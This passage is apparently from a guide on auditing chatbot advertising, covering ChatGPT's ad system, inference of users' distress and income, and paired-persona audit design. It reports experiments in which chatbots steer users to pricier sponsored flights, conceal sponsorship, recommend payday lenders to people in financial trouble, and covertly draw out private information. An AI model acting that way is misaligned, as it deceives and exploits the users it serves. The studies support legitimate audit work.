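A seller may also care about lasting traits, such as how easily a person worries. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people and trained classifiers to sort these users into three levels of each trait. The classifiers beat chance in several cases but not all. For extraversion, accuracy rose 44% relative to the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was one in three, that rise would bring accuracy to about 48%, so the classifier would still be wrong slightly more often than right.

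*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a best accuracy of 61% for classifiers that predict personality traits from chat histories. The classifiers did well on agreeableness and emotional stability, the trait closest to distress, but poorly on conscientiousness. They did better with longer histories, so the people who confide in a chatbot most would be the easiest to classify.

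Other studies of personality have had mixed results. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring* used seven commercial models to score personality from people's spontaneous thoughts and video diaries. The scores matched people's own ratings about as well as, or better than, ratings by someone who knows them. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested three models on 555 real interviews and found much clearer limits. A diary about one's inner life is an unusually rich source, so an assessor shouldn't expect similar results from everyday requests.

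### Income and financial stress

Zaman and Garimella tested whether removing personal details makes chat logs safe to share. They used complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed every message in which a filter found the user stating things like age, gender or religion, and asked a language model to guess who the people were. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into a number between 0 and 1:

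| Trait | Language model | Simpler classifier | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The first 5% of a user's history usually contained most of the information that indicated country and gender. The model's errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male, young or Western, and it classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

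The income test was much smaller, with 212 of the Indian participants. The model chose among four monthly income brackets, from under 20,000 rupees to 100,000 or more. It scored 0.56 using their ChatGPT histories and 0.62 using their Google searches. The paper gives no baseline for income, so it isn't clear how much better these scores are than always choosing the most common bracket.

Zaman and Garimella found that the guesses from Google searches failed because well-off people search for ordinary things and students look up expensive ones. The model therefore placed many high earners too low and some poorer people too high. A similar mistake seems likely in chats, where a question about designer coats may come from someone who can't afford one.

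Income is also a poor stand-in for financial stress, because a person on a good salary can be behind with the mortgage and one on a small pension may owe nothing. Zaman and Garimella did not ask participants about arrears or debt, and the depression and personality studies did not test for money trouble either. An assessor therefore cannot get the sensitivity or specificity of a label such as "short of money" from their results.

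Often a system wouldn't need to infer anything, because people mention money themselves. About 35% of the 1.24 million messages in the original collection contained personal information. Of these, 5.9% concerned wealth or salary and 11.6% concerned mood, mental state or personality, or roughly 2% and 4% of all messages. These shares may be too high, because the model was instructed to assume that whatever users ask about concerns them.

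Removing personal details from chat logs may not remove signs of money trouble. The filter's instructions gave "How do I pay my loan?" as an example of a message that is safe to keep. That made sense for a study of age, gender and country, but a company that bought logs cleaned this way could still find people struggling with debt.

An assessor who needs better evidence could run a small study, asking consenting users whether they had missed a bill in the past three months and comparing their answers with a model's ratings of their chats. The assessor should report results separately for users who mentioned money in their chats and those who didn't, because only the second group's results show whether the model can infer money trouble from other cues.

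### Chatbots that draw information out

A chatbot can also ask users directly about their distress. In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), 132 adults in the UK and China completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, both on their own and in conversation with a chatbot. The scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91, and 45% of people got exactly the same score both times. An app that worked such questions into a friendly chat could probably learn more about a user's depression than by analysing their choice of words.

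Asking questions also helps a chatbot infer personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot's estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's own questionnaire scores when it steered the conversation towards revealing topics, compared with 0.22 in a more natural conversation. People did not enjoy the steered conversation any less.

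In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave 84 people chatbots that helped with an ordinary task while secretly trying to obtain private information. Even without special tactics, the chatbots obtained some private information in 54.8% of cases. Adding persuasive tactics roughly tripled disclosure of the specific information the researchers wanted. The version that adapted its tactics to each user succeeded 73.3% of the time on average.

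The participants generally didn't notice. They thought the questions were necessary for good advice and rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. An assessor therefore can't rely on user complaints or satisfaction scores to reveal this practice. Zhang and colleagues built these chatbots for an experiment rather than testing products already on the market.

The chatbot's questions are the best place to look in a real product. An assessor can list every personal question it asks a test persona and mark those it did not need for the task. When Denise asks for a recipe, the chatbot may need to ask about allergies but not about her rent. "What's keeping you up?" is harder to judge, because a kind friend would ask it too. The judgment then depends on whether the company keeps the answer, and for what purpose.

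### Which inferences users accept

People seem to mind these guesses less than one might expect, as long as the guesses stay with the chatbot. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their histories. The participants were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was correct and they did not want the system to have or reveal that information.

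Their answers also depended on who would use the inference. They were generally comfortable with the company that runs the chatbot using it, even if they worried about privacy overall, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. Some wanted to correct wrong inferences, while others would keep an accurate one but wanted to control who else could use it.

The study included only 18 people, all willing to hand over their chats, so it can't show how common these views are. It does suggest that companies shouldn't treat a user's acceptance of a memory feature as permission to use the same material for advertising. Denise may be glad that her companion remembers the funeral but still object to a lender learning about it.

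### Is text too poor a guide to matter?

A sceptic could fairly object that none of this amounts to reading emotions, because people joke, exaggerate and hide things. The weak result from ordinary ChatGPT histories supports that objection. Even the questionnaires are imperfect. Tieleman and colleagues used a language model to check users' conversations against their PHQ-9 scores, and it found direct contradictions in about 10% of cases. The objection is strong when the purpose is diagnosis or deciding whom to send help to.

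Selling requires much less accuracy, because a seller can profit from a classifier that is often wrong if the people it flags differ enough from everyone else. In the example with 10 distressed people in 1,000, only 7% of the flags are right, but a flagged user is still about seven times as likely to be distressed as the average user. The classifier that Sehgal and colleagues tested was weak, but by their figures about 34% of the people it flagged had at least moderate symptoms of depression, against roughly 21% of those it did not flag.

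This reply shows that a company could use such a label but is no evidence that any company does. It also affects what an assessor has to prove. A system that wrongly labels Denise as depressed has still inferred a state, and the error is no defence if the label changes what the app offers her. The assessor should therefore record separately whether a label exists and whether it is correct.

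## Checking how advertisements are matched to conversations

The choice of advertisement is one of the few commercial decisions an outsider can observe, because the advertisement appears on the user's screen. The reasons for the choice are much harder to see, but OpenAI has published a fair amount about how ChatGPT's advertising works. Its documents indicate where an inference about grief or money trouble could affect which advertisement is chosen.

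### ChatGPT's advertising business

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026, according to its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Only logged-in adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans saw them. In May the company opened a self-service tool for advertisers and let them pay by the click, as it described in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). By 31 August the platform had tens of thousands of advertisers and was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The programme had reached 89 countries by late October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

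Advertisements in ChatGPT usually appear as a labelled card below its reply. In October, OpenAI announced picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). A month earlier, in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, it had announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an advertisement chat with a business's sponsored agent. OpenAI says that an advertiser sees the messages a user sends it through an advertisement, so if Denise told a lender's agent about her rent, the lender would presumably learn about it directly from her.

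Subscribers to the Plus, Pro and business plans see no advertisements. Free users can turn them off, but then get fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation. Even before any targeting, the audience for advertisements therefore leans towards people who can't or won't pay much for a chatbot.

### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

Suppose Denise also uses ChatGPT on the free plan. She asks for cheap dinners for one and mentions that payday isn't until Friday. While the chatbot writes its answer, a separate system looks for an advertisement. According to EconoTimes, this system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing what a text is about, and uses them to find advertisements that might fit. A language model then interprets the chat and proposes candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM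 Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reported that the model interprets intent across several turns, so the remark about payday could still affect the choice of advertisement three messages later.

The queries are probably the best place to look for an inferred state. If the query were "money help for widows" instead of "cheap recipes for one", it would describe Denise rather than what she asked for. An assessor with access to OpenAI's systems should read a sample of the queries. Advertisers can't do this check because they never see the queries, and according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI doesn't plan to give them reports on individual prompts. A lender that promises not to target people in distress therefore can't check which conversations its advertisements appeared in.

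Advertisers influence the match in other ways. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, an introduction for businesses, OpenAI invites them to write "context hints" describing the conversations where their product may be relevant. The hints guide the system but don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular chat. Advertisers can also use custom audiences, which in online advertising are usually lists of people the advertiser already has data on. An assessor should ask whether a lender can upload such a list, because the inference that someone is short of money could then be made outside ChatGPT.

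Filters remove advertisements that break OpenAI's policies, have run out of budget or duplicate another. The rest enter what OpenAI calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. OpenAI describes the auction only in outline, so the example below uses invented numbers and a common method, multiplying each bid by a relevance score.

A meal-kit company bids $3 per click and gets a relevance score of 0.8, for a total of 2.4 (3 × 0.8). A lender bids $5 and gets 0.4, for a total of 2.0. The meal-kit company wins and pays $2.50 per click (2.0 ÷ 0.8), the smallest bid that would still match the lender's total. Suppose the system then treats the payday remark as a sign that Denise needs money and raises the lender's relevance score to 0.5. The lender's total becomes 2.5, so its ad replaces the meal-kit ad, and it pays $4.80 per click (2.4 ÷ 0.5).

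After the auction, a final check can suppress an advertisement that the system classifies as inappropriate or that arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement appears as a card under the reply. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence the answers. Checking whether a chatbot's answer favours a sponsor requires a separate test.

The system also takes expected outcomes into account. Most campaigns are now billed by the click or aim for a result such as a purchase, and advertisers send OpenAI purchase data so that it can measure and improve the campaigns. With that data, the software could learn which chats lead to loans without storing any label for money trouble. Nobody has observed this in ChatGPT, but a check that only searches the database for labels could miss it.

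Clicks can also give the advertiser clues about a conversation. Suppose a company writes hints about budgeting on one income and adds a tracking code to the link in those advertisements. If Denise clicks the link, the company can use the code to guess what she was discussing, even though OpenAI never shared the chat.

### Whether past chats and memories count

OpenAI's help page for users, also called *Ads in ChatGPT*, confirms that past chats and memories can influence the choice if the user's settings allow it. There are two switches, one for personalised advertisements and one for past chats and memory:

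| Setting | What the system may use |
|---|---|
| Both switches on | The current chat, past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements |
| Personalisation on, past chats and memory off | The current chat, including replies that ChatGPT has personalised, and reactions to earlier advertisements |
| Personalisation off | The current chat and basic context such as general location and language |
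| Temporary Chat | Nothing, because no advertisements appear |

OpenAI doesn't state outright whether personalised advertising was on by default in the US, but its descriptions suggest that it was. In February, the company said that it matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with advertisements. It described personalisation as something users could manage, but didn't mention asking for their consent first. The help page also illustrates the controls with both switches on.

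A later article, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026), reported at the end of August that OpenAI would instead ask users to opt in before it drew on their past activity. The article doesn't name a region, but it appeared just after OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced a launch in 31 European countries. OpenAI says personalised advertisements are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The rules therefore seem to differ by country. An assessor should open a new account in each country under review and photograph both switches before the first advertisement appears.

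Turning off the use of past chats may not fully stop them from affecting which advertisements appear. If ChatGPT mentions the funeral from memory in a reply, the funeral becomes part of the current chat. An assessor who wants a clean comparison should therefore turn off ChatGPT's memory as well.

The controls also include a page of topics that the system uses to make advertisements more relevant. The page is unusually good evidence because it comes from the company and any user can read it. If "bereavement" or "debt" appeared there after a test persona had only hinted at them, the assessor would have evidence that the system had inferred the topic and stored it. An empty page would prove less, because the system may use signals that it doesn't list.

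### What the placement policy excludes

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, excludes ads from what it calls sensitive user contexts. These include unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, such as exclusive attachment or the displacement of human support. They also include significant mental distress and sensitive health conditions affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. The personal vulnerability category includes grief, loneliness, relationship distress, housing instability and serious financial hardship. Nearly everything Denise has told her companion app would qualify under the policy as written.

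The policy leaves considerable room for judgment. OpenAI considers the subject of a conversation, whether that subject is central and whether someone discloses a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference doesn't necessarily exclude a chat from advertising. That is sensible up to a point, since a user who mentions a late grandmother while asking about her cake recipe may not be in distress, but people often mention their troubles in passing. Denise's request for cheap dinners might well remain eligible, although a lender could learn more from her remark about payday than from the recipe.

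In the US, approved advertisers may advertise credit cards, personal loans and mortgages, case by case. OpenAI does not accept advertisements for debt settlement, credit repair or debt assistance, or any from government bodies, including public service announcements. Many debt-settlement firms deserve the ban, but if the exclusion misses Denise, she could see an advertisement for a loan but not for debt advice or a government hardship scheme.

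The policy also describes a test that applies to the conversation rather than the person. Suppose Denise talks about her husband's death on Monday and asks about washing machines in a new chat on Thursday. With both switches on, the system may use Monday's chat to select relevant advertisements on Thursday. OpenAI describes no rule extending Monday's exclusion to Thursday. Personalisation may therefore last longer than the protection, so the later chat is more important to test.

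### How the rules changed during 2026

At launch, OpenAI said it would keep advertisements away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. It published its first full policy in March. In April it stopped blocking advertisements by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, but continued to bar them from sensitive conversations. In July it set out which health and finance advertisers could apply, and in August it confirmed that US lawyers could advertise. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and mid-August.

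The November update gave more detail on sensitive conversations, and OpenAI presents it as a clarification of existing policy. So the company has loosened its restrictions on topics but now describes more precisely which personal circumstances it excludes.

April's change matters most here because it relaxed the rule about topics and made OpenAI's protection of vulnerable users depend more on inferring their state. Until then, OpenAI blocked advertisements in all conversations about financial advice. This protected Denise without anyone having to assess her state, but it also kept advertisements away from a student writing an essay on debt, which cost OpenAI money and did the student little good. Now the student may see an advertisement and Denise should not, so the system has to tell them apart.

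### Detecting distress in order to exclude it

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how a language model can tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive. The model will certainly make mistakes. The company loses directly only when the model wrongly flags a conversation as sensitive and withholds an advertisement, while a missed case exposes someone like Denise to one. An assessor should therefore ask who sets the threshold for excluding advertisements, and whether the people responsible for advertising revenue can change it.

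*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes OpenAI's plans for evaluations by two outside firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, which tell advertisers whether their advertisements appear in suitable places. The results could show how often the exclusion fails. But the firms' clients are advertisers, who may worry more about appearing beside a violent story than beside a lonely person's request for a recipe.

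Even a perfect exclusion would leave open what else the company does with the detection. The strongest evidence that a label serves only to exclude would come from the system's design and logs:

- The placement check can read the label, but the models that rank advertisements and predict purchases cannot.
- The company deletes the label soon after the decision, or keeps it only where safety staff can reach it.
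- Nobody uses the label, or a score derived from it, to build audiences, set prices or time offers for subscriptions.
- When the check suppresses an advertisement, the company also discards the queries and relevance scores from that chat.

In EconoTimes' account, the final check comes after the system has interpreted the chat, found candidate advertisements and run the auction. A distressing conversation may therefore have gone through most of the sales process before the system withholds the advertisement. That does no harm if all the data is then deleted, but any data kept could help to train the models that choose later advertisements.

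OpenAI's method of keeping advertisements from minors illustrates the same problem. It uses a model to predict which users are under 18, based partly on when and how they use ChatGPT and what they discuss. This behavioural profiling is meant to protect minors, but similar signals could indicate sleeplessness or isolation.

Outsiders can test only the label's effects. State attorneys general, who have opened an inquiry into ChatGPT's advertising and data, are better placed to request the design documents, access records and deletion logs. They could also request the results of OpenAI's own experiments, such as any that tested whether loan advertisements earn more in chats just below the threshold for exclusion.

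### Meta, Microsoft and Google

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared what six AI services had officially documented by May 2026. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, and Perplexity said that companies could not pay to appear in its product listings. The other services all connect chats or searches to advertising, in rather different ways:

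| Service | Where advertisements appear | What the company may use | What to record in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below replies and during image generation | The current chat, plus past chats and memories if settings allow | The card, its explanation and the topics page |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below replies | The whole conversation in a session | The introduction, which explains the connection to the chat |
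| Google AI Overviews | Above or below AI-written search summaries, and within them in some countries | Google's existing auction systems and signals | The search, the position and the account's earlier activity |
| Meta AI | Across Meta's platforms | Interactions with its AI | Facebook and Instagram feeds over the following days |

Meta's practice, in place since December 2025, differs most from ChatGPT's. Meta says it may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the content and advertisements they see across its platforms. Qiu and Mei found no disclosure of paid placements inside Meta AI's replies. An auditor who watched only the chat window would therefore see no advertisements and might wrongly conclude that the conversation had no commercial use.

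A rule like ChatGPT's against showing advertisements near sensitive chats would also do little to protect Meta's users. If Denise told Meta AI about the funeral and saw a loan advertisement on Instagram two days later, the advertisement would comply with the rule because it didn't appear near the chat. To protect her, Meta would have to keep what she said out of her advertising profile. Meta has confirmed that chats can affect advertisements, but its statement doesn't establish that it infers distress from them.

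Microsoft introduces each advertisement with what it calls an "ad voice", and an auditor can compare these introductions. If Denise asks about washing machines and the introduction refers to her tight budget, Copilot has used the earlier part of the session. Google is harder to audit because it draws advertisements for AI Overviews from existing search and shopping campaigns, so a difference between two personas could come from its ordinary search advertising rather than the AI-written summary. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertisements to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of paid advertising inside the Gemini app.

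### Who sees ChatGPT's advertisements

The largest study of this question is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published on 5 August 2026. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa also discussed it in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026) for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers.

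Accounts representing lower-income areas were more likely to receive advertisements. The odds of receiving one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 in median household income, an odds ratio of 0.98. This effect compounds, so an account representing an area with an income $10,000 higher would have about 18% lower odds (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). For a gap of $50,000, the odds would be roughly 64% lower, though the exact figure is uncertain because 0.98 is rounded. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship with race, but warned that the sample was too small to rule one out.

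This finding is about how many advertisements people see. It doesn't show that poorer accounts saw more loans or worse offers. Retail and information companies placed about 57% of the advertisements, and consumer goods dominated. The researchers built the accounts around the characteristics of neighbourhoods, and ChatGPT uses general location even when personalisation is off, so advertisers may simply have chosen certain areas. The simulated conversations may also have differed in ways that attracted advertisements.

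The study therefore can't establish that ChatGPT inferred anyone's income from what they typed, and the researchers did not conclude that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. Assessors have reason to control location carefully, because two personas with different postcodes could see different advertisements even if nothing they wrote about money affected the selection.

### Working out a paired-persona audit

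To test whether disclosing grief and rent arrears leads to more loan advertisements in ChatGPT, an assessor can compare two personas, only one of which discloses them. Both personas need new accounts with the same age, location, language, device and settings. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok, used the price of the device to represent income, so using different phones could distort the comparison.

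The distressed persona first says her husband has died and the rent is two months late. The comparison persona writes an equally long and personal message about her husband's new job. Later, each opens a new chat and asks the same question, such as how to choose and pay for a washing machine. The assessor looks for loan advertisements in the later chat, because the placement policy should keep them out of the earlier one. Both personas' chats should run at the same time of day, since advertisers' budgets can run out.

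Imagine that loan advertisements appear in 10% of the comparison persona's conversations, and that the assessor wants to be able to detect a rise to 15%. The usual choices are a significance level of 5%, which limits how often chance alone would produce a positive result, and a power of 80%, the probability of detecting the rise if it is real. These correspond to multipliers of 1.96 and 0.842 in the standard formula for comparing two shares. The average of the two shares is 0.125, so the number of conversations per persona is:

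n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 686

That makes 1,372 conversations in total, if each is independent. Conversations on the same account usually aren't independent, because one conversation may affect the advertisements in the next. With 20 conversations per account and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the assessor would have to multiply the sample by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Each persona would then need about 1,338 conversations, spread over 67 accounts.

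The assumed 10% may also be too high. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* reports fewer than three collected advertisements of any kind per 100 conversations. If loan advertisements appeared in only 1% of conversations, detecting a rise to 1.5% would take about 7,750 conversations per persona, even before correcting for shared accounts.

Questions about shopping should produce more advertisements. In a test of 50,000 prompts, they appeared for 25% to 30% of commercial queries (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). The share can vary a lot by subject. Among US desktop users, advertisements appeared in 47% of video gaming chats (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*). A short pilot would show the assessor how often loan advertisements appear in answer to the chosen question, which matters more than the overall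 rate.

Counting only loan advertisements can miss a difference in targeting. Suppose 30% of the comparison persona's conversations contain an advertisement, and a third of those advertisements are for loans. For the distressed persona, a protective rule reduces advertisements to 20% of conversations, but half of them are for loans. Both personas see loan advertisements in 10% of their conversations, even though loans make up a larger share of the distressed persona's advertisements. The assessor should report the total number of advertisements, the number for loans and the share that are for loans.

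If the distressed persona sees more loan advertisements, the assessor can repeat the test with past chats and ChatGPT's memory turned off. If the difference disappears, the earlier disclosure probably caused it. The assessor can also test grief and money separately, using a third persona who mentions only the bereavement and a fourth who mentions only the arrears. If loan advertisements increase only after the mention of arrears, the system could be responding to the earlier topic. An increase after the bereavement alone would be harder to explain unless the system had inferred something about the user's state.

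A null result would mean only that any effect was probably too small for the audit to detect under the settings and on the dates tested. OpenAI changes the system often. For example, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* cites three people familiar with the deals, who describe two outside firms as a new source of advertisements. An assessor should record the date of every conversation and repeat at least part of the audit after changes like this.

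## Testing whether distressed or poorer users get worse recommendations and prices

ChatGPT's advertisements usually appear on a card below the reply, so users can see that they are separate. If a sponsor influences the reply itself, users will find that much harder to notice. A company could also charge some people more without changing the advice it gives them.

An assessor should test recommendations and prices separately because they need different comparisons. The first test compares what the chatbot recommends with and without a sponsor, and the second compares what different people pay for the same thing. In experiments, most chatbots favoured a sponsor when told to. The best evidence on prices comes from shops, and none of it shows a chat app charging people according to their mood.

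### Whether chatbots favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, listed seven ways in which a chatbot can put a company's interests before the user's:

1. It recommends an expensive sponsored product over an equivalent cheaper one.
2. It brings up a sponsored alternative after the user has chosen something else.
3. It promotes the sponsored product with lies or flattering language.
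4. It doesn't mention the sponsorship.
5. It hides a drawback of the sponsored product.
6. It sends the user to a sponsored service for a task it could do itself.
7. It recommends a sponsored service that is likely to harm the user.

They then tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In the main test, each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking website. Its system prompt, the instructions a company writes and the user doesn't see, named three randomly chosen airlines and asked the model to "prioritize displaying" their flights. Two other wordings produced much the same results. None of the three wordings ordered the model to recommend a sponsored flight.

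The user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to recommend one of two similar flights. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, usually more than twice the price of the other, which cost $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

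In a second test, the user asked to book the cheaper flight by name. GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored flight in 88% of replies, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but when models brought up the sponsored one, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and its sponsorship 65% of the time. The models that left out prices were mostly weaker ones, but even the strongest left out the sponsorship.

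The table shows five of the models, with averages across types of user and reasoning settings where the paper allows it:

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Concealed the sponsorship when raising the flight | Recommended a sponsored payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | Up to 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
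| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lender but was the worst of the five at disclosing sponsorship. An assessor therefore shouldn't combine these tests into a single score or assume a model that passes one will pass another.

These results show what models do when a company tells them to favour a sponsor, but are not evidence that any particular company gives such instructions. The newest of these models are also about a year old. An assessor should rerun the tests on the product's current model, with its real system prompt if the company will provide it.

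### Whether poorer users get worse advice

Wu and colleagues included hints about the user's wealth in each request, such as a job as a neurosurgeon or in a warehouse. In this test, models gave worse advice to users who seemed richer, recommending the expensive flight to them 64.1% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for users who seemed poorer.

Letting the models reason before answering widened the gap. It raised the rate for well-off users by 17.5 percentage points. For poorer users it lowered the rate by 9 points, but the margin of error was 10.5 points, so that change may be due to chance.

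However, the two groups differed in more than wealth. The well-off users were mostly flying to a concert, a holiday or a visit to friends, while the poorer ones had a crisis at home, such as a relative whose care had fallen through. The models may have been responding to the crisis as well as to the users' wealth. To separate the two effects, an assessor needs four personas, one for each combination of rich or poor and troubled or untroubled, all making the same request.

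Wu and colleagues separated wealth out better in a follow-up, where they stated how much money the user had and what commission the company would earn. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₀ − c₁) ÷ w + γ × r × c₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ is the price of the cheaper one, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ converts the total into a probability. The model's starting tendency to recommend the sponsored flight is α. Its response to the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth is β, and its response to the commission is γ. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but less than 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000, so a model with a positive β recommends the expensive flight less often to the poorer person.

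Most models responded to the user's wealth and, less consistently, to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table*, a May 2026 reproduction of the study, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. At a 10% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight 10% of the time to a user with $500, 70% to one with $5,000 and 88% to one with $200,000.

Most of that increase comes between $500 and $5,000, where the user becomes able to afford the ticket. The model may be avoiding recommendations the user can't buy, which would also suit the company. Wu and colleagues tested this and found that models still recommended the expensive flight 21.4% of the time on average when users could afford only the cheaper one. When users could afford neither flight, the figure was 31.5%, although buying the ticket would have put them in debt.

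Some models also treated poorer users worse in the second test. With reasoning on, Llama 4 Maverick brought up the unwanted sponsored flight with 53% of poorer users and 31% of well-off ones, and Qwen 3 Next had a similar gap. An average across models can hide these gaps, so an assessor should report the result for the product's own model.

### Recommending a payday loan to someone in trouble

The loan test is much closer to Denise's situation. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote two payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". Both offer short-term loans at very high cost. The user then asked what to do about a financial problem. In one version the rent was due in a few days and the user was a few hundred dollars short, and in another the user needed insulin for a younger brother.

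Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time. Under the instruction, the models could easily have declined by deciding that the loan wouldn't benefit the user, as Claude evidently did.

The reproduction had even starker results. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and ten models with downloadable weights did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures come from a search for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would also count. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%. That sample is too small to support the figure, because the true rate could be close to 10% even if the check found no errors. But most of the replies would still have promoted the loans at that error rate.

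Both studies show that distressed users get bad advice, but they can't show that it's worse than the advice other people get, because neither included a user without money trouble. The bad advice may matter more to Denise than the comparison. The users also stated their problem outright, so the models didn't have to infer it. An assessor could test for an effect of distress by having two personas ask how to borrow $400 until Friday, one bereaved and behind on the rent and the other waiting for an employer to reimburse travel expenses.

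### How a short request removes most of the steering

*Just Ask for a Table* also tested what users can do about sponsored advice. In the flight test, the researchers added a short request that the model list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models, and from 53% to zero across the two OpenAI models.

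Part of the effect must come from telling the model to pick the cheapest flight, because a request that did this without asking for a table cut the open models' rate to 2.4%. Telling the model to ignore any instruction to favour sponsors cut the rate to 3.7%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser worked much less well, leaving the rate at 20.1%.

Instructions from the company were less reliable. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, its rate fell from 45% to 26%. But Wu and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight more often in nearly all cases. An assessor therefore can't accept such an instruction as proof that the chatbot puts users first.

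Asking for a table protects only people who know to do it, and the researchers didn't try it on the loan test. It may not help much there, because a table comparing two payday lenders would still leave out the option of talking to the landlord. The researchers concluded that safety training was the only available control for harmful products.

In an audit, an assessor could ask a product for a recommendation and then, without mentioning price, ask for a neutral table of the options. If the table shows an equally good and cheaper product that the chatbot didn't recommend, the assessor has a reason to look for a sponsor. This isn't proof of sponsorship, since models also make poor recommendations when no sponsor is involved.

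Both studies used a second model to classify the replies, and the reproduction showed that the results depend on which model is used. Three models classified the same 1,000 replies and put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed even more about whether replies concealed sponsorship, with one finding this in 5% of replies and the others in about a third. An assessor should keep every reply and have people check a good-sized sample.

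### Whether users notice

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. One group saw no advertisements, one saw unlabelled personalised advertisements included in the chatbot's answers, and one saw them with a "Sponsored" link below each reply that contained one. The system inferred each person's demographics, interests and personality from at most half an hour of chat, and used this profile to choose products and decide how to present them.

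About half of the people in the labelled group didn't notice the link, and only four clicked on it. People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated its answers more credible and helpful than people who had no advertisements did. Some mistook the product links for sources. In one case, the chatbot inserted a plug for the design software Canva into a participant's cover letter, as if the applicant had written it.

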